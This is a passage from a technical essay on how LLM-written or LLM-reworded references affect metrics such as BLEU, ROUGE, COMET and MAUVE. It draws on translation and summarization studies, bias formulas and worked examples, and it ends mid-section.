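Counting 66 features separately produces a long list of differences. Biber's method shortens it to six dimensions, each combining features that tend to rise and fall together across many texts. One runs from involved writing, such as a chatty letter, to informational writing, such as an encyclopedia entry. Another runs from references that depend on the situation ("over there", "later") to explicit ones.

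Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used these dimensions to compare 16 models with human authors. They also split human texts in two and had the models continue from the first part. But an author's style drifts even within a text, so they divided each model's shift by a measure of that drift:

b = mean(h₂ − m) / SE(h₂ − h₁)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the scores of the two human parts on one dimension, m is the score of the model's continuation, and SE is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average drift. A value near zero means the model stayed close to the author's style on average.

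The b scores are useful for comparing models on the same texts and for seeing the direction of each model's shift. Their size also depends on the number of texts, because a standard error shrinks as that number grows. A score of 20 therefore does not mean that the model's shift is 20 times the normal variation between two pieces of human writing.

Those directions were largely the same. Most models moved toward informational writing, explicit reference and less abstract writing, but they imitated the degree of narrative quite well. This fits the habits Reinhart and colleagues found, since nominalizations and phrasal coordination count toward explicit reference in Biber's scheme, and passives count toward abstract writing. A language model can reproduce human style, though the versions most people use generally don't. The base version of Llama 3.1 was the best match in English, and its shift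 was about as small as the drift between two parts of a human text.

Temperature had no systematic effect on style, but adding ChatGPT's long standard instructions to the prompt changed GPT-3.5's style considerably. The same model may therefore write references in a different style in a chat app than through a programming interface. Asking for a human style is probably not enough to make a model write like a human. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that prompting only marginally reduced some of the stylistic differences.

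### Rewording a human reference

A reference written by a person may lose its human style when a model rewords it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models revised human essays. Their revisions contained 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns than the original drafts. Even when the instructions called for minimal edits, adjectives rose by 40% to 87% and pronouns fell by 31% to 56%. People who revised the essays usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

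Essays contain more personal writing than news summaries, so a model can remove more pronouns when rewording them. Still, a larger analysis suggests the effect is general. Zhivar Sourati and co-workers examined more than 880,000 texts of various kinds and found that LLMs made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A reworded reference may therefore keep the facts a person chose to include but lose much of that person's phrasing.

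### Which differences matter for a reference

A reference-based metric doesn't measure whether the reference repeats its own words, so a high MTLD doesn't make a model-written reference fairer. Varied vocabulary could even do harm with a surface-overlap metric, because if a model writes "crossing" to avoid repeating "bridge", few candidates will match that word.

When an evaluation has several references per text, variation between them helps. The claim that model texts are "less variable" has reasonable support for differences between texts in grammar and style. It has little support for vocabulary within each text, which is usually more varied in recent models' writing than in people's.

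When each text has only one reference, there is no variation between references to lose, but the way the references differ from human writing still matters. If they use phrases like "the closure of the bridge" where most people would write "the council will close the bridge", a candidate with the same noun-heavy style has an advantage on every test item, and instruction-tuned models tend to share that style. Averaging over a larger test set won't remove this advantage, because it doesn't vary randomly from one item to the next.

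## How uniform references change metric scores and rankings

A style that all the references share will raise some candidates' scores, but it changes the ranking only if some systems gain more than others. If model-written references gave every system ten extra ROUGE points, the scores would be inflated but the order would stay the same.

### When a change in scores changes the order

Let S_P(a) be the average similarity of system a's outputs to the references that people might write, and S_Q(a) the average similarity of the same outputs to the references that models might write. Human references separate systems a and b by S_P(a) − S_P(b), and model-written references separate them by S_Q(a) − S_Q(b). The bias from switching is the difference between these two gaps:

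bias(a, b) = [S_Q(a) − S_Q(b)] − [S_P(a) − S_P(b)]

If switching to model-written references changes two systems' scores by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. Their order reverses when the switch favors the lower-scoring system by more than the gap under human references. A small bias can do this when the systems score close together, as LLMs often do. *References Matter* reports that on SummEval, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of an article differed by about 35 ROUGE-1 points on average, and summaries by different LLMs differed by far less.

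The formula only compares one set of references with another. To find out which set gives the better ranking, someone has to rate the systems' outputs.

Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, argue more generally that a metric should measure every system on the same scale. They studied XCOMET, the metric that agreed best with human ratings in a 2023 comparison, on Chinese-to-English translations. The human ratings subtract points for errors, so lower numbers are worse. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the system that raters placed first, but −10.2 for the system they placed last. XCOMET ranked that last system 12th instead of 15th.

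To measure how much a metric overrates some systems relative to others, von Däniken and colleagues fit one curve that predicts human ratings from metric scores for all systems together. They then subtracted each system's actual average rating from its predicted one. The most overrated system came out 2.0 points too high and the most underrated 0.8 too low, a spread of 2.8, while the human averages ranged only from −6.6 to −2.1. The researchers didn't vary the references, so their result doesn't show what caused these differences, though uniform references are one possible cause.

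### A worked example

Suppose a newspaper article reports that a river flooded a valley and hundreds of people had to leave. Three people and three models each write a six-word reference. System A produces "severe flooding displaced hundreds of families", and system B produces "hundreds fled when the river rose". The article supports both. The score is the number of shared words divided by six, which equals ROUGE-1 F1 because every text has six words.

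| Reference | Writer | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| severe flooding drove hundreds from homes | Person | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| hundreds fled as the river rose | Person | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| flooding displaced hundreds across the valley | Person | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| **Mean, human references** | | **0.39** | **0.44** |
| severe flooding displaced hundreds of residents | Model | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| severe flooding displaced hundreds of people | Model | 5/6 | 1/6 |
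| severe flooding forced hundreds of residents | Model | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| **Mean, model-written references** | | **0.78** | **0.17** |

With human references, B leads by 0.06. With model-written ones, A leads by 0.61, so the bias is 0.61 + 0.06, or 0.67. A's score doubles and B's falls by more than half, even though both systems' summaries are unchanged and none of the model-written references is a bad summary.

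### Narrow spread and a shifted center

The model-written references in the example have two separate problems. They vary less than the human ones, and they always use a construction that only some people use.

Suppose that 60% of people open their summary with the flood and 40% open with the residents who fled. A candidate scores 0.8 against a reference with the same opening and 0.2 against one with the other opening. One system always opens with the flood, and another always opens with the residents. The first system's average score is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.56. The other rows of the table follow in the same way:

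| References that open with the flood | Flood-first system | Residents-first system | Gap | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (people) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 | |
| 100% (a narrow model) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 40% (a shifted model) | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.12 | −0.24 |

The narrow model always writes what most people would write, so its references exaggerate the majority style's lead fivefold and never match a valid minority style. If the residents-first system also covered the story better, and this earned it an extra 0.2 with any reference, it would win with human references (0.64 to 0.56) but lose with the narrow model's (0.40 to 0.80).

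The shifted model's references vary exactly as much as the human ones, but most of them make the choice that only a minority of the human references make. A measure of between-text variation would not detect this shift, so someone who checks only whether model-written references are diverse enough can miss it.

Real model-written references probably have both problems, since models vary less than people and have habits such as GPT-4o's frequent use of participial clauses. Prompting for variety or using several models may make the references more varied, but it won't bring their average closer to human writing if every version differs from it in the same way.

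Under the mean rule, a candidate's word-overlap score depends only on the proportion of references that contain each of its words. "Severe" occurs in one of the three human flood references and in all three model-written ones, while "fled" occurs in one human reference and in no model-written one. Averaging these proportions over a candidate's six words gives the means in the first table. Variety helps under this rule only because a varied set contains more of the words that valid candidates use.

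### Shared habits and the habits of one model

Which systems gain from model-written references depends on whether the references' style is common to most models or specific to one. If nearly all instruction-tuned models write in a certain way, references in that style favor them over systems that write differently, such as an older summarizer that copies sentences from the article, or a human writer included for comparison. When only instruction-tuned models are compared, much of this advantage cancels out. If the references have the habits of one particular model, the advantage remains, because only that model and its close relatives benefit. Such habits are easy to detect. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports that texts by each of three models resembled that model's own texts on other topics more than they resembled texts by the other two.

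References from several different models dilute the individual habits but leave the shared ones in place.

In *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) come close to isolating the effect of traits that machine translations share. They took translations from a 2021 competition and replaced the human references with machine translations in which professional annotators had found no errors. When they compared two systems, the reference always came from a third, so neither system could gain by matching its own output. On news texts, the share of system pairs that BLEU put in the same order as human raters fell from 73.8% to 64.7%. For chrF, it fell from 74.1% to 61.4%. Poor quality is an unlikely explanation, since the annotators had found no errors. Vamvas and colleagues observe that the machine translations followed the source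 sentence more literally than the human references did, which would favor literal systems. The size of the effect may not carry over to current LLMs, because the experiment used 2021 translation systems that had all learned from similar data.

The clearest case of a single system's habits carrying over involves human editors. Translation companies often have people correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, and the result keeps much of the machine's wording. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) examined 24,220 corrected English-to-Hindi translations at Amazon. The corrected version was closer to the output of the old system, which the editors had started from, in 55% of cases and closer to a newer model's translation in 24%.

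They then used such corrections as references to score eight versions of the newer model. The version trained with their own method passed all of an LLM judge's quality checks 14.9 percentage points more often than the original model, and professional translators confirmed most of that gain on a subset. But it had the lowest BLEU, chrF and COMET scores of the eight. A version trained to imitate the corrections gained 8.4 BLEU points but only 1.8 points on the quality checks. The version trained with their own method scored low partly because it used everyday borrowed words, as the company's style guide required, where the editors had kept formal Hindi ones.

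The contrast makes the metrics look somewhat worse than they are. The new training method deliberately makes the corrections less likely, which partly explains the poorer match with them, and the result of the judge's accuracy check did worsen by 5.4 points. Still, a company that relied on BLEU here would have picked the model that imitates the corrections.

Public test sets have had this problem too. In *Detecting Post-Edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, Kloudová, Bojar and Popel suspected from BLEU differences that the Czech reference of a 2020 translation competition was based on machine output, and confirmed it by finding traces of editing in individual sentences. In *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, Zouhar and Bojar (2024) compared that reference with three other human translations of the same texts. Metrics using it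 agreed least with human ratings, with an average tau of 0.129, compared with 0.154 for the best reference. They also considered it the poorest translation of the four, so its machine origin may explain only part of the difference.

### Why ten references can be worth little more than one

More references are an obvious remedy when model-written ones cost almost nothing. How much they help depends on how closely they resemble one another.

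Suppose that the scores a candidate gets from n references each have variance v, and that any two of these scores correlate at r. The correlation is high when the references share their wording, because a candidate that misses one of them then misses the others too. The variance of the mean score is:

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The mean of m independent references would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of references:

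m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten references are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones at r = 0.2, and to only 1.2 at r = 0.8. However many references an evaluator adds, the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. Both values of r are only illustrations, but when references are near-copies of each other, even a hundred are equivalent to about one.

This formula covers only random error. As more model-written references are added, the mean score converges to S_Q, regardless of S_P. In the flood example, B scores exactly 1/6 against every model-written reference. An evaluator who took this agreement as a sign of reliability would trust the score completely, although it is less than half of B's average against human references. B's scores against the human references range from 1/6 to 5/6, which shows that the score depends on the reference's wording.

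*Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (2021) reports that combining three human references gave narrower confidence intervals than using one or two. Narrower intervals are an improvement only if they still contain the true quality score.

Systematic error may be a bigger problem than random error in a large evaluation. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) simulated repeated evaluations of 1,324 pairs of translation systems and 136 pairs of summarization systems by resampling the test data. BLEU put 14.1% of the translation pairs in the wrong order, and 12.7% would have stayed wrong with an unlimited test set. For ROUGE on the summarization pairs, the figures were 29.6% and 29.4%. The references were human-written, and the study doesn't separate the errors due to the references from those due to the metrics. It does show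 that metrics' errors in ranking systems are mostly systematic, so steadier scores would correct few of them.

Using several references helps when people write them and the aim is to score single sentences. Zouhar and Bojar measured how well metric scores agreed with human judgments of individual translations. Averaging over four human references raised the mean tau to 0.166, from 0.154 for the best single reference. In a larger pool that included edited versions of the four, agreement improved up to about seven references and hardly improved after that.

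### Differences between metrics

The bias is larger under the maximum rule, where a candidate needs only one good match. With the human flood references, B scores 0.83 and A scores 0.50. With the model-written ones, A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.17. The bias is 0.67 + 0.33, or 1.00, compared with 0.67 under the mean. The maximum rule benefits most from varied references, so it is affected most when a uniform set replaces them. This does not make the mean generally better. Zouhar and Bojar found almost no difference between the two rules with human references, although *References Matter* found that ROUGE rankings were steadier under the mean.

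Learned metrics should suffer less from uniform wording, because training on human ratings can teach them that "fled" and "were displaced" are both acceptable. The experiment with machine-translated references supports this, up to a point. Besides BLEU, chrF and COMET, Vamvas and colleagues tested a neural metric called Prism, which estimates how likely one text is as a paraphrase of the other. The original version has never seen human ratings, so they trained a second version on ratings to find out what the training changes. The figures are the percentages of system pairs in the same order as human raters put them, averaged over three language pairs:

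| Metric | News, human references | News, machine references | TED talks, human references | TED talks, machine references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 73.8 | 64.7 | 71.4 | 53.2 |
| chrF | 74.1 | 61.4 | 70.9 | 55.6 |
| Prism | 77.0 | 64.0 | 73.2 | 53.3 |
| Prism, trained on ratings | 77.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 61.1 |
| COMET | 69.3 | 68.5 | 76.8 | 68.0 |

Chance would give 50%, so BLEU and the original Prism were almost useless on TED talks with machine references. Prism is a neural network but was no more robust than BLEU, which suggests that the protection comes from training on ratings rather than from the ability to recognize a paraphrase. The protection is incomplete, since COMET lost almost nothing on news but an average of nearly nine points on TED talks. The change on talks varied widely by language pair. COMET's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 53.8% for English-to-German, or from 66 correct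 pairs out of 78 to 42, but improved for Chinese-to-English.

A learned metric may also give higher scores to model-like candidates whether humans or models wrote the references. This effect would cancel out of the bias formula, so comparing the two kinds of reference would not reveal it.

Some metrics compare whole collections of texts instead of matching each candidate with its own reference. The best-known is MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed for open-ended writing such as stories. It turns every text into an embedding, groups similar embeddings into clusters, and compares how the two collections are distributed over the clusters. A system loses points for writing texts that are rare in the reference collection, and also for failing to write kinds of text that are common there. MAUVE measures both errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

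KL(P|R) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x)/R(x))

For the second error, P(x) is the share of reference texts in cluster x, and R(x) is the cluster's share of a mixture of the two collections. For the first error, the system's distribution replaces P. The mixture keeps the result finite when a cluster is empty in one collection. Varying the mixture's proportions traces a curve, and the score is the area under it. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only if the two distributions are identical.

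Pillutla and colleagues used human text as MAUVE's reference collection. If model text replaced it, a lack of variety in that text would directly distort the scores. In the flood summary example, if the clusters differ only in their openings, a system that opens with the flood 60% of the time, as people do, scores 1 against the human collection. It scores lower against the narrow model's collection, because the 40% of its texts that open differently count as errors. A system that always opens with the flood gets the perfect score instead. MAUVE normally penalizes a lack of variety, but a uniform reference collection would make it penalize variety. The maximum rule can't reduce this effect, because one close match doesn't make up for a difference in proportions.

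### A precedent from translation

Evaluators had trouble with uniform references before language models wrote any. Translators tend to follow the source sentence phrase by phrase, which leaves traces of its word order and vocabulary in the translation. Linguists call the result translationese. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) raised the concern that such references reward systems that translate in the same literal way.

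Freitag and colleagues used 1,997 English news sentences and 22 systems that had translated them into German for a 2019 competition. They paid professional linguists to write a second set of references and to paraphrase both sets. In a trial run the linguists changed very little, so the final instructions were to rewrite each sentence as much as possible while keeping its meaning.

Tau between BLEU's ranking and the human ranking was 0.72 with the official references and 0.79 with the paraphrased version, which put about eight more of the 231 pairs of systems in the right order. Paraphrasing the second set of references raised tau only from 0.76 to 0.77. The effect was clearer among the top seven systems. Human raters put Facebook's system first, but it came sixth on BLEU with the official references and first with the paraphrases. On the previous year's test set, paraphrasing raised tau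 from 0.75 to 0.91.

The most direct test of the mechanism used three systems that differed in how natural their German was. One was trained only on existing translations. Another added a model that rewrote the output to sound more natural. The third was trained on existing translations and on original German text paired with machine translations into English, a technique called back-translation.

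| | Existing translations only | With rewriting | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, official references | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

With the official references, BLEU ranked the worst system first. Compared with the paraphrases, these references biased scores in its favor by 5.0 points against the system with rewriting and 1.9 points against the one with back-translation. Because BLEU scores are much lower with paraphrases, the direction of these biases is more informative than their size. The correct order in the last row depends on differences of 0.2 points, and three systems would be ranked correctly by chance one time in six, so the result for all 22 systems is better evidence.

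Much of the high BLEU score against the official references came from stock phrases. The most frequent four-token match for Facebook's system, occurring 28 times, was the German for "he said" with its comma and full stop. Against the paraphrases, the top matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

Adding a second standard reference did not solve the problem. BLEU with both sets gave a tau of 0.75, between the values for the two sets alone. Zouhar and Bojar did find gains from adding references, but they scored single sentences, where averaging removes a lot of noise. A system's score already averages over 1,997 sentences, so it has little noise left to remove, and two translators with the same habits can't correct each other's bias.

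More accurate references did not guarantee a better ranking either. Raters gave the paraphrases slightly lower marks for accuracy than the originals (81.8 against 85.3 for the official set). But freer wording did not always help. In the Czech comparison, specialists who often restructured the sentences wrote the freest of the four translations. Metric scores based on it agreed slightly less well with human judgments than scores based on an ordinary professional translation (0.147 against 0.154). A reference can also differ so much from what any system writes that few good candidates match it.

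The German study shows that human authorship doesn't make references neutral. The bias formula uses human references as its baseline, but they may be narrow, shifted or poor. In a 2023 competition, raters gave some of the human translations unexpectedly low marks. *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, 2023) describes a way to build replacement references from the systems' own translations and their human ratings. According to *Evaluating Automatic Metrics* (2024), high-quality references of this kind could agree better with human ratings than the originals did. But the method requires people to rate the machine translations first, and an evaluator who just asks a model for references hasn't collected those ratings.

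## Adding model-written references to a human one

Paraphrases by professional linguists made BLEU's ranking of German translation systems more accurate. A language model can write such paraphrases cheaply, and the evaluator can keep the human reference as well. The best evidence for model-written references comes from using both together.

### Ten rewordings of one reference

*Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Div-Ref, which starts with a test set that has one human reference per item. GPT-3.5 rewords each reference ten times, following a different instruction each time. Six of the instructions are to change one feature of the text (order, structure, voice, tense, tone or style). The other four are to rephrase it without changing the meaning, use synonyms, make it more formal and make it less formal. The metric then compares the candidate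 with all eleven texts and keeps the highest score. GPT-3.5 has to reword the references only once per test set, because later users can reuse the rewordings.

Their example is a translation from Chinese with the human reference "The apple is my most loved fruit but the banana is her most loved". The candidate, "My favorite fruit is apple, while hers beloved is banana", is clumsy but correct. It shares no pair of neighboring words with the reference, so its BLEU score is only 0.014. The score isn't exactly zero because software for scoring single sentences usually replaces zero counts with small values. One of GPT-3.5's rewordings of the reference contains "favorite fruit" and another contains "apple, while". Adding three rewordings raises BLEU to 0.251. BERTScore, which was already high despite the different wording, rises only from 0.923 to 0.958.

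Higher scores prove little, since extra references can only raise a score under the maximum rule. Tang and colleagues therefore checked whether the metrics agreed better with people. Their main test used WMT22, a 2022 translation competition in which experts rated the output for three language pairs. The table gives the percentage of system pairs in the right order, over all three language pairs, and tau for individual Chinese-to-English translations:

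| Metric | Pairs, human reference | Pairs, Div-Ref | Pairs, Div-Ref with mean | Tau, human reference | Tau, Div-Ref | Tau, Div-Ref with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 71.5 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 0.145 | 0.194 | 0.166 |
| chrF | 75.9 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 0.147 | 0.191 | 0.105 |
| BERTScore | 77.4 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Prism | 76.3 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 0.257 | 0.281 | 0.231 |
| COMET | 82.8 | 83.9 | 81.8 | 0.356 | 0.368 | 0.339 |
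| BLEURT | 84.7 | 84.7 | 81.8 | 0.361 | 0.377 | 0.355 |

Adding the rewordings improved BLEU's accuracy the most but did not help BLEURT, a learned metric, rank systems better. Even with the rewordings, BLEU was less accurate than BLEURT with a single human reference, so an evaluator who can run BLEURT would gain more by switching to it than by adding references to BLEU.

The method also worked outside translation. On SummEval, agreement with human ratings improved for nearly every combination of metric and criterion. On PASCAL-50S, where people chose the better of two image captions, the caption metric SPICE matched their choice more often. The gain was 3.6 percentage points when both captions were written by people but one was irrelevant, and 2.9 points when one was written by a person and the other by a machine. BERTScore became slightly less accurate at comparing human captions with machine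 ones.

### Variety, number and accuracy of the rewordings

When Tang and colleagues simply asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase, it mostly swapped individual words. The average embedding distance between two rewordings was 0.032, and the ten instructions raised it to 0.049. For Chinese-to-English, the simple request improved tau by an average of 0.017 across the six metrics, compared with 0.029 for the ten instructions. Some instructions helped more than others, with ten less formal versions giving a gain of 0.024 and ten changes of tone giving 0.004. For English-to-German, however, the simple request did slightly better than the ten instructions (0.023 against 0.019).

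Generating more rewordings kept helping, especially for surface-overlap metrics, but the gains for neural metrics leveled off. Tang and colleagues suggest that more than about 20 may not be worth generating. These diminishing returns fit the formula for the effective number of references, since rewordings of one sentence share many words.

Ten rewordings may also include duplicates. For the reference "Is there a way to punish him?", GPT-3.5 returned the reference itself once and "Can he be punished in any way?" three times, which leaves seven new sentences. One of the seven is "Was there a way to punish him?", because an instruction asked for a change of tense. A system that produced this sentence by mistake would now get a perfect score.

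Tang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to check whether the rewordings kept the original meaning, and 94.6% passed. Removing the rest barely changed the results. They suggest that this is because the maximum rule ignores poor references. It does ignore a poor reference that no candidate resembles, but an incorrect rewording can still raise the score of a system that makes the same error. The risk is greater in specialized texts such as finance or biomedicine, where Tang and colleagues warn that rewriting technical terms could make the evaluation inaccurate.

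### Maximum or mean

Zouhar and Bojar found that the maximum and the mean worked equally well with several human references, but the choice matters more with rewordings. When Tang and colleagues used the mean to rank systems, they kept 2.2 of the 3.0 points gained on average, and chrF and BERTScore did slightly better than under the maximum. For individual translations, however, the mean often did worse than the human reference alone, with average tau falling by 0.011 for Chinese-to-English and by 0.028 for English-to-German. *Improving Metrics for Speech Translation* (2023) also reports that, with generated paraphrases, the mean agreed less well with human judgments than the maximum.

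The likely reason is that each of Zouhar and Bojar's references was a complete translation that a person had tried to do well, while Div-Ref by design produces versions that are too formal, too casual or in another tense. Under the mean, the human reference counts for only one eleventh of the score, and a good candidate loses points for not resembling the odd versions. Some of these losses vary randomly from sentence to sentence and cancel out over a test set, which would explain why the rankings were harmed less. Evaluators who use BLEU don't have to choose, because its built-in pooling of references did about as well as the maximum (78.5% of pairs and a tau of 0.188).

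Taking the highest score across references helps only if a candidate's scores differ from one reference to the next. In *SQuALITY* (2022), a dataset with several human reference summaries for each long document, the highest score was close to the average, and using more references didn't improve agreement with human ratings. A long summary probably overlaps about equally with any reference on the same topic, so adding reworded references may help less for long texts than for single sentences.

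### Selecting references for diversity

An evaluator can also generate many references and discard those that resemble the others, instead of prompting for variety. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Multiple References Era*, gave GPT-3.5 each source sentence with its human reference and generated 40 translations. They computed each translation's Self-BLEU, which is its BLEU score against the other generated translations, and kept only those that scored below 35. They chose this cutoff by trial, so it may not suit other languages or models.

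Zeng and colleagues report their main results for a version of BLEU that splits words into smaller pieces. On WMT22, its accuracy in ordering pairs of systems rose from 74.1% with the human reference to 79.6% with all the generated ones and 81.3% after selection. BERTScore with one human reference reached 77.4%. The 2024 version of *Towards Multiple References Era* selects for accuracy as well as diversity and reports a gain of up to 9.5 points. Learned metrics gained less, with BLEURT rising from 84.7% to 86.4%. For these metrics they used the maximum score, because the mean and other rules they tried made the results worse.

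Their results on SummEval, with ten generated references, were less consistent. The correlation between ROUGE-2 and human ratings of relevance rose from 0.185 to 0.284, but for ROUGE-1 it fell from 0.256 to 0.253.

### What the human text contributes

The 81.3% is not strictly a result of adding references to a human one. Zeng and colleagues found that including the human reference made surface-overlap metrics worse at scoring whole systems in all three language pairs, so they left it out. For individual sentences it helped, and they kept it. But GPT-3.5 had seen the human reference in both cases, and a further experiment shows how much that mattered. For Chinese-to-English, they compared different sources of references, using two generated references per sentence:

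| References | Correlation for systems | Tau for single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One human reference | 0.728 | 0.140 |
| GPT-3.5, shown the human reference | 0.793 | 0.193 |
| GPT-3.5, shown only the source | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| Commercial translation systems | 0.537 | 0.180 |

GPT-3.5's references were better than the human reference for scoring whole systems only when the model had seen the human reference. The human text presumably kept the model from misreading the Chinese source and repeating the mistake in every version. Seeing the human reference made no difference for scoring single sentences.

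Success with rewording is therefore only weak evidence that references a model writes from scratch will work. Today's models translate much better than GPT-3.5 did, but the problem remains. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, built references from the output of seven current models. Where automatic selection chose badly, human raters scored those references up to 17 points below the best competing systems.

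### Replications with newer models

Rewording continues to help when newer models do it, though the evidence is thin. Javorek, Železný and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Reference*, had GPT-4o-mini write five paraphrases of each reference for translations from American Sign Language, and kept the best BLEU score. The rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.657 to 0.685. For the 48 translations whose original BLEU score was very low or very high, it rose from 0.578 to 0.659. With only 70 sentences, the overall difference could easily be due to chance. The translations being scored were also poor, averaging 1.45 out of 5 in human ratings, and came from a small model built for the task. *LLM-Based Multi-Reference Evaluation for Efficient and Robust Assessment of Phrase Break Annotations* (2026) reports better agreement with human judgments on a quite different task, marking where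 a speaker should pause.

Another test avoids human ratings by comparing models that should score equally. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained some models on an English text collection and others on its Spanish translation, so that both could learn the same facts. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions in the matching language. Under the usual scoring method, which picks the option whose exact wording the model considers most probable, the two groups differed by more than two points. The gap fell below one point when the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write up to five alternative wordings of every option and used the most probable wording of each. The trend was the same when GPT and Gemini wrote the paraphrases, and open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters were also sensitive to phrasing.

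Their experiment also shows why every answer option needs the same treatment. Rewording only the correct answers raised the smallest English model's accuracy by about 8 points on one set of science questions, and rewording only the wrong answers lowered it by about 12. Adding many references to some test items and few to others would distort the scores in a similar way, since each extra reference is another chance of a match.

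### Candidates that write like the rewriter

The WMT22 systems date from 2022 and the rated SummEval systems from 2017 to 2019, so few could have shared GPT-3.5's style. The results on these test sets therefore don't show what happens when the candidates come from the model that reworded the references, or from a similar one.

Even under the maximum rule, added references can raise some scores more than others. In the flood example, suppose the only human reference is "hundreds fled as the river rose". System B scores 0.83 and system A scores 0.17. Adding the three model-written references raises A to 0.83 and leaves B unchanged, so the two systems tie, which is reasonable for two acceptable summaries. If the human reference is "severe flooding drove hundreds from homes" instead, A rises from 0.50 to 0.83 while B stays at 0.17. An unusual phrasing therefore scores well only if the human reference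 happens to share it. Under the mean, A would score higher than B in both cases.

Some of the figures from Zeng and colleagues hint at such an effect, although they collected them for another purpose. They wanted to know whether extra references reduce the advantage of a system that has seen the test set during training. They scored Japanese-to-Chinese translations with the same version of BLEU:

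| System | Human reference | Generated references | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation system | 27.1 | 52.8 | 25.7 |
| Same system, trained on the test set | 35.9 | 53.1 | 17.2 |
| BLOOMz, which had seen the test set | 34.5 | 49.1 | 14.6 |
| Claude | 22.2 | 49.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.9 | 52.4 | 29.4 |

As Zeng and colleagues hoped, the generated references reduced the gain from training on the test set. Such training raised scores by 8.8 points with the human reference but only 0.3 with the generated ones, because a memorized answer matches just one phrasing. This is an advantage of extra references, since evaluators seldom know what a model was trained on. With BLEURT, the gain shrank much less, from 2.5 points to 1.3.

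However, GPT-3.5, which Zeng and colleagues used to generate the references, gained the most: 3.7 points more than the ordinary translation system and 2.1 more than Claude. On BLEURT, which depends less on exact wording, GPT-3.5 and Claude gained almost the same amount. This pattern would fit GPT-3.5 being rewarded for its own phrasing, but its translations may also have deserved higher scores than they got with a single human reference. Zeng and colleagues had no human ratings of these translations, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

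## Replacing the human reference altogether

Div-Ref and similar methods start from a human reference, so a mistake in that reference can reappear in every rewording. The main argument for replacing the human text is that models now often translate and summarize better than the people paid to write references.

### How human references rank against systems

WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, runs a competition in which professional raters judge the human reference alongside the systems' translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the results for language pairs in which raters had marked each error and its severity. A segment is a sentence or a short passage:

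| Year | Language pair | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1 and 3 of 16 (two references) | 30% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1 of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1 of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1 of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12 of 16 | 87% |
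| 2024 | English to German | 6 and 9 of 19 (two references) | 42% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8 of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2 of 15 | 32% |

A human reference came first for five of the six pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three in 2024. This is probably because the systems improved, not because the references got worse. The Spanish reference had the smallest share of faulty segments in the table and still came eighth, while the English-to-Chinese one came first with errors in 86% of its segments.

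Three language pairs are a small sample, but the next competition covered more. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the human reference was in the top group for only six of 15 pairs. It was in the fourth group for English-to-Serbian but alone at the top for English-to-Icelandic, 20 points ahead of the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a 100-point scale.

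Different agencies translated different language pairs, and the organizers chose source texts for their difficulty. A low rank may therefore reflect one agency's work more than the limits of human translation. But current models would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is well over a year old.

LLM judges are a risky way to choose which references to replace, because automatic checks are least reliable in the languages where a human reference is most valuable. Kocmi and colleagues had two models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, score the human references for 13 of the pairs. The Russian reference got the lowest average score and the Icelandic one the second lowest. Human raters also ranked the Russian reference fairly low, in the third group, but the Icelandic reference was the one that beat every system by 20 points. Command A, which its developers had not optimized for Icelandic, scored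 that reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did.

### Human and model-written summaries

For summaries, the advantage of models is smaller. The raters in *References Matter* graded five human summaries and four model-written ones for each GUMSum document, on a scale from 1 to 5, and picked the best and worst of the nine. The last two columns give the share of documents for which they picked a given summary. For people, this is the average for one human summary:

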